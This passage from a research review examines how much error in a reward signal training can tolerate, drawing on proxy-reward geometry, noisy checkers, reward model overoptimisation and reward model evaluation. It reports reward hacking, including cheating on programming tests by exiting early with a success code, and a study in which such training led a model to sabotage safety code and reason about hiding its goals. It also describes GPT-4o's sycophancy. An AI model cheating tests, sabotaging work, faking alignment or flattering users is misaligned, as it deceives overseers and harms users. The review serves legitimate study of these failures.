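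True return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The other cases may still have had high regret. If true return climbs to 0.6 out of a possible 1 and stays there, the drop is zero but regret is 0.4. The 19.3% also depends on the mix of near and distant proxies in the sample, so it is not the chance that a designer's mistake will do harm.

Larger angles led to larger drops, but the drops were mostly small. In a separate set of worlds with random transitions, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line that gives an average drop of about 1% of the range at 45° and 3% at 90°. The angle explains only 8% of the variation, and a few drops were much larger than the average. Drops were slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states had no clear effect, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on the worlds being small, though all of them are tiny compared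 with a real task.

These drops may be small because random mixing spreads the error over the whole world. The experiment therefore measures tolerance for unsystematic error. The catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues instead concentrate the error on one very bad outcome, and a designer who forgets something people value makes an error that is always in the same direction.

### Why true return turns downwards

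Karwowski and colleagues also explain why optimisation often helps before it hurts. In the geometric picture behind the STARC distances, each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. The points for all policies form a solid shape with flat faces.

From a point inside the shape, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move straight in the proxy's direction. If the true direction is less than 90° away, this also raises true return. Eventually the path hits a face and must turn to follow it. The proxy keeps rising, more slowly, but the new direction may be more than 90° from the true one, in which case true return falls.

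Suppose the face makes the path turn 60° to the right. Each unit of distance then raises the proxy by cos 60°, or 0.5, instead of 1.

| True direction, relative to the proxy's | Change in true return per unit before the turn | Change per unit after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20° to the left | +0.94 | +0.17 |
| 45° to the left | +0.71 | −0.26 |
| 45° to the right | +0.71 | +0.97 |

The first two rows differ only in the size of the error, and the larger error turns a gain into a loss. The last two rows have errors of the same size, but one proxy leads to a loss and the other to a faster gain. A more accurate proxy is safer because a face has to turn the path further before true return falls. More optimisation is riskier because the path meets more faces and the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance.

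### Stopping before the turn

This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's, and scales the proxy so that moving one unit straight along its direction gains 1. Karwowski and colleagues prove that moving from one policy to another lowers true return for at least one possible true reward if and only if the proxy gains less than sin θ per unit of distance. The designer should therefore stop when the next step would gain less than sin θ per unit of distance.

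In the example, the proxy gains 0.5 per unit after the turn. This is above the limit of 0.34 for θ = 20°, so training can continue, but below the limit of 0.71 for θ = 45°, where training must stop.

The rule guarantees that true return never drops along the path. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case return. Both guarantees require a correct upper limit on the angle θ. If θ is larger than the assumed limit, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

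The guarantee held in every run, but stopping early lost an average of about 10% of true reward in worlds with random transitions, 21% in the trees, around 30% to 40% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff grids. As the last row of the table above shows, a designer who knows only that the angle is at most 45° has to stop at the turn, even if the true direction is the one where most of the gain is still to come.

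Among runs in which full optimisation caused a drop, the fitted line implies that stopping early breaks even when the drop is about 21% of the range. The average drops were far smaller, so in these worlds the early-stopping rule usually lost more than it saved. The rule would suit a task where a rare large loss is unacceptable.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest a less wasteful version for designers who can pay for better information. The designers train until the rule requires them to stop, use an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and then continue training. If the proxy keeps improving towards the true reward, this process provably reaches the best policy. The researchers did not test it at scale.

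### Random mistakes by a checker

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary how often the reward is wrong. Many train language models on programming or mathematics, where an automatic checker can provide a nearly exact true reward, and corrupt some of the checker's results during training.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training a model with a checker that can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Let J be the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their theory, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ, where η sets the learning speed and σ is the spread of the rewards. Only J can change the sign of this rate, so it determines whether wrong answers become more or less likely. If the checker accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is 0.1, and in theory the model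 still learns to answer correctly every time, only more slowly. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. In experiments on Python programming, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Training runs have a limited length, so slow learning is a loss in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems. With a fixed probability, they inverted all the verdicts on a given problem's answers. They then used an uncorrupted checker to score the model on 90 other problems. Trained with no inverted verdicts, the model scored 0.890, up from 0.487 before training. The loss was within 1 percentage point at error rates up to 20%, 2 points at 30%, and substantial at 40%. With so few problems and runs, the loss at 20% could have been nearly 3 points, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

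Such high error rates are tolerable because fresh random errors mostly cancel out. If a checker inverts 30% of its verdicts, a correct answer still receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, so the average reward ranks answers correctly. A checker that always accepts one kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, even if its overall error rate is low, because training can push the model towards that answer. Plesner and colleagues note that their random errors do not represent errors of this kind. When they used other language models as checkers, the best score was 0.871 with a large checker and 0.704 with a small one, compared with 0.900 with the exact checker. Each language-model result comes from a single run, and the two models differed in more than their error rates.

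A designer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained models on mathematics with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. Two simple corrections brought the results close to those from training with an error-free checker.

These findings are compatible with the older ones because the two involve different kinds of error. The mistakes in Pan and colleagues' proxies stay the same throughout training, so they never average out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds a theoretical reason not to rely on error size alone: an error's effect on true reward also depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm.

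Other recent work with fixed errors gives less direct evidence. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) found across 15 environments that agreement between the proxy and the true objective affected how often agents exploited the proxy, but that frequency doesn't measure how much true reward they lost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reuses the traffic and epidemic tasks but varies the correlation only when scoring finished policies.

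These measurements are easy to make when the true reward is known. The true reward can even replace human judges. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses simulated people who choose between runs according to the true reward. But relying on a known reward limits the experiments to goals that somebody can write down, and a designer would not normally need a proxy for those.

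### Whether weak agents can forecast strong ones

A designer who had tested the speed proxy only on small networks would have approved it. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, because true reward can fall sharply with little warning.

Abrupt changes occur because an agent switches policy when it becomes able to find or carry out one with a higher proxy score, and the new policy need not resemble the old one. The pit example has the same kind of jump: raising the payment from 7.77 to 7.78 hardly changes the reward function, but it changes where the best policy goes. Tests that use weak optimisation may also be least informative about good proxies. Karwowski and colleagues found that the closer a proxy was to the true reward, the later true return peaked, so a test that stops early may cover only the rise.

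Weak agents can also make a tolerable error look harmful, as the under-trained agents that chased a payment of 5 did. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern among coding agents, which could see one set of tests while they worked and then faced a hidden set. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank as capability rose, though it never reached zero.

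The proxies here differ from those in Pan and colleagues' study, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A correct program passes every valid visible test, so no exploit can outscore it, whereas blocking the ramp produces a higher average speed than merging does. Greater capability is more likely to do harm when an exploit outscores the intended behaviour.

Designers can sometimes check this without a strong agent. In a small world, they can calculate the proxy's best policy exactly, as in the pit example. In a larger one, they can write a suspected exploit by hand and compare its proxy score with that of honest behaviour, as in the cleaning task. The comparison lets them predict which a stronger agent would prefer, but only for exploits somebody has thought of.

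Another option is to compare a strong agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people trust. Pan and colleagues tried this on 74 policies trained on five of their traffic and epidemic proxies, using several measures of how far the actions differed. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One measure scored 88% on the epidemic proxy but 57% on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Another scored 75% on that traffic proxy and 45% on the epidemic one. Every measure scored below 60% on at least one proxy, and all of them require the strong agent to exist already.

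## Evidence from language models

Nobody can write down the true utility function for a chat assistant, so researchers cannot score one as they score an agent in a small simulated world. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

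### Overoptimisation curves

They used two optimisers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure as the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. They wrote d for its square root and scaled the gold score so that the starting model's responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two curves fitted the results:

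- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. For best-of-n, the curve's slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain is gone, and the selected response is no better than a random one. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

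The next table applies the best-of-n curve to illustrative coefficients, with α fixed at 1.

| β | Responses sampled at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Responses sampled when the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | 1.00 | 24 million |
| 0.20 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 200 billion |
| 0.125 | 24 million | 2.00 | about 10^28 |

Reducing β by a fifth makes nearly ten times as much sampling safe, but raises the best gold score by only a quarter.

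The ratio β/α is one way to measure a reward model's error, and the curve gives a tolerance threshold for it. Picking the best of 60,000 responses gives a d of about 3.2. At that d, the gold score has not passed its peak if β/α is below about 0.16, and the chosen response does no worse than a random one if β/α is below about 0.32. A developer can find the ratio only by optimising against the reward model and checking the gold score, or by extrapolating from other reward models. The curve doesn't give regret, because nobody knows the gold score of the best attainable response.

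The best-of-n formula extrapolated fairly well. Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every reward model size, so the fitted curves differed only in β.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect.

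A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding is based on only two model sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one optimiser doesn't apply to the other.

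The fall after the peak is evidence that the reward model's error is not independent and normally distributed. If it were, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, as in the earlier calculations. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping.

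Gao and colleagues' experiment does not account for differences between the gold model and people. Human labellers can choose a response that only appears to be what they want, and a curve fitted to gold scores cannot reveal this error. Gao and colleagues also expect that a system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model could break the smooth trends, much as Pan and colleagues' simulated agents changed behaviour abruptly.

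### What later work confirmed and revised

The reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of the responses as the gold standard. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' result on language model size, because in direct alignment one network serves as both the language model and the reward model.

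In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula for the effect of data, which the original study lacked. They assume that the values of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can then improve on it by at most σ√(2K), which explains why gains first rise with the square root of the divergence.

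The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the others, so a policy can at most find the best of those 2M that suits the prompt. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, so the divergence budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the second limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

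In this model, the gain levels off instead of falling. A proxy correctly inferred from the data gives every response its expected value, so further optimisation never lowers the expected result. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a reward model that generalises wrongly from its data, not just one that has too little data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support the exact formula. Reaching these peaks in practice also requires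 knowing when to stop increasing n.

Developers can delay the peak by collecting fresh comparisons during training and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds raise the final gold score by β·d·log k if the coefficients stay constant, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models, which helps when their errors differ.

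### Whether held-out accuracy predicts the outcome

Before optimising against a reward model, developers usually test its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss, a measure related to accuracy, are equally robust whatever their size and training data.

A reward model's accuracy predicts its best-of-n results well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts, for most of which the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They ran 113 reward models on it, then used each model to choose among 16 responses to each question in areas including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

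The link between a reward model's test score and the performance of the language model trained with it is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that shared its base model and had learned from similar kinds of prompts all raised that average to about 60, although their own test scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The results were much worse when a reward model came from a different base model or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the language model at all.

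Earlier studies also found a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation and found that reward models with similar accuracy gave different results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on the original RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which uses comparisons that reflect individual users' preferences, claims that its scores match performance more closely than those of other tests, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

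This is partly because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model ranks three likely responses correctly but scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it picks the best one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model in proportion to how far each score is from the average, so the language model learns almost nothing from these three.

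*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training time to reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to responses from the current policy. The paper proves that the training time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

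Researchers tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained some proxy rewards on the language model's own responses and others on a standard dataset. They also compressed the true reward to make a proxy with perfect accuracy and low variance.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
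|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised true reward more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but these figures come from only a handful of reward functions.

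These results concern speed, and the proxies' advantage shrinks with longer training because true reward levels off sooner and may fall. Proxies that were accurate on the standard dataset but inaccurate on the model's own responses trained the model poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. A high-variance reward model can therefore be the best choice for a short run even if it is no more robust to strong optimisation. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model varied with the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models is right for all language models.

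The effect of an error also depends on which responses it applies to. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified policy, that if the starting policy almost never gives certain responses, rewarding them wrongly has a negligible effect over a limited amount of training. The guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, so it doesn't cover unlimited optimisation. The result fits Bukharin and colleagues' finding that ordinary optimisation seldom reached serious errors, even though a directed search found them for every prompt.

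Some errors in a proxy reward help training. If a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward can stall near the mediocre one for a long time. A proxy that underrates the mediocre response avoids this delay. The paper uses these results to weight ranking mistakes by how much harm they do. The weighted accuracy usually predicts outcomes better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with outcomes can still be weak.

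A reward model can also choose the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. Training with one steadily improved a language model, but with the other, the language model's performance collapsed while its reward kept rising.

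Lai and colleagues then checked the reasons behind the correct verdicts. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the reward model correctly chooses the kinder reply, but does so because it has bullet points. On one benchmark, the reasons did not match the reference explanation in 59% of the harmful reward model's correct verdicts and 40% of the useful one's. The other two benchmarks showed similar gaps.

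Bullet points and kindness may go together in the test pairs, but a language model under training can add bullet points without making its responses kind. This explanation is plausible, though the comparison covers only two reward models, which differ in other ways. The language model Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the match, so it is unsurprising that it got the best score on this measure.

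### Random and systematic errors in the reward

Researchers can avoid having to measure the error by corrupting a chosen share of the rewards themselves. In the programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a model lost little performance when the checker gave wrong verdicts on up to 20% of the problems. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the reward function's outputs while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the rewards were correct. Random flips mostly cancel out here too, so the average reward still favours correct answers.

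This cannot be the whole explanation for some results on Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carry no useful information about correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues concluded that training brought out abilities the Qwen model already had, such as working through a problem in computer code.

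Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest exactly for more than half. It reproduced none on a benchmark released after the model. When they trained Qwen models on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance.

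A high score after training with bad rewards is therefore weak evidence of tolerance unless the same training works on other models and on new problems. The same caution applies to the 72%, which also came from a Qwen model. But the theory of random error doesn't depend on results from Qwen models, and neither does the general finding that moderate noise slows learning more than it misdirects it.

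Random errors can also cancel out earlier, while the reward model is learning. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 33.6% of the 300,000 comparisons mislabelled. They drew these errors at random once and kept them fixed. Peak gold scores still rose with the amount of data in nearly the same pattern, though the published fits don't show how much the noise lowered the gold score at each size.

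Systematic errors are different because a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a checker judges every answer correctly, except that it always accepts wrong answers containing a certain phrase. If a model starts with 60% correct answers and uses the phrase in 1% of its wrong ones, the checker misjudges only 0.4% of its answers. But if the model learns to use the phrase every time, it earns full reward without solving anything. So an error rate a hundred times smaller than in the mathematics experiment can do far more damage.

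Researchers have found such errors in trained reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and chat benchmark results were better. The researchers concluded that a reward model's susceptibility to such exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

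The overall error rate combines both kinds of error, so it cannot be the tolerance threshold by itself. Measurements of score tails do not separate them either, because a modest bonus for apologies or length can misdirect training without producing extreme scores.

### From an error in the reward to a learned objective

The mathematical results in the earlier sections assume that the optimiser maximises the proxy. In a language model, the reward affects behaviour less directly. It determines which behaviour training strengthens, but in new situations the trained network may behave in ways that were never scored during training.

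MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a code that the test system counts as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

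Other bad behaviour increased at about the same time as the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding different goals. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

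When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The faulty tests rewarded the same cheating with or without this wording, so the error in the reward cannot by itself explain the difference in behaviour.

This limits what measuring reward error can establish. The 2ε rule applies to the function that a system maximises, if it maximises any. A reward function might be exactly right about safety research and wrong only about some programming tests, yet training on those tests could still lead a model to sabotage the research. The learned objective can also be better than the reward, for instance if the model never encounters the errors during training. Estimating tolerance for a trained model therefore requires testing its behaviour in other situations as well as measuring the reward's accuracy.

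The study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often. The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked. They also measured how often the model misbehaved, which doesn't show whether it has a single stable objective.

### A withdrawn update to GPT-4o

A plausible improvement to the reward can go wrong in ordinary use, as it did with GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model, then the main one in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

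OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

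Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since users may enjoy flattery that does them no good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

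The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had changed the model's standing instructions in response to user feedback and its own monitoring. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The loss stopped growing because people could still correct the error, as Grace had argued might happen when AI systems can be replaced.

This case cannot establish a tolerance threshold. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the amount of optimisation or any measure of how much worse the update was for users. Several things changed at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the harm came from the thumbs-up signal. The case also came to light because the update failed. OpenAI says that user ratings are often a useful signal, but updates in which similar signals did no harm do not lead to such reports, and one failure is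 not enough to estimate how often errors of this size cause harm.
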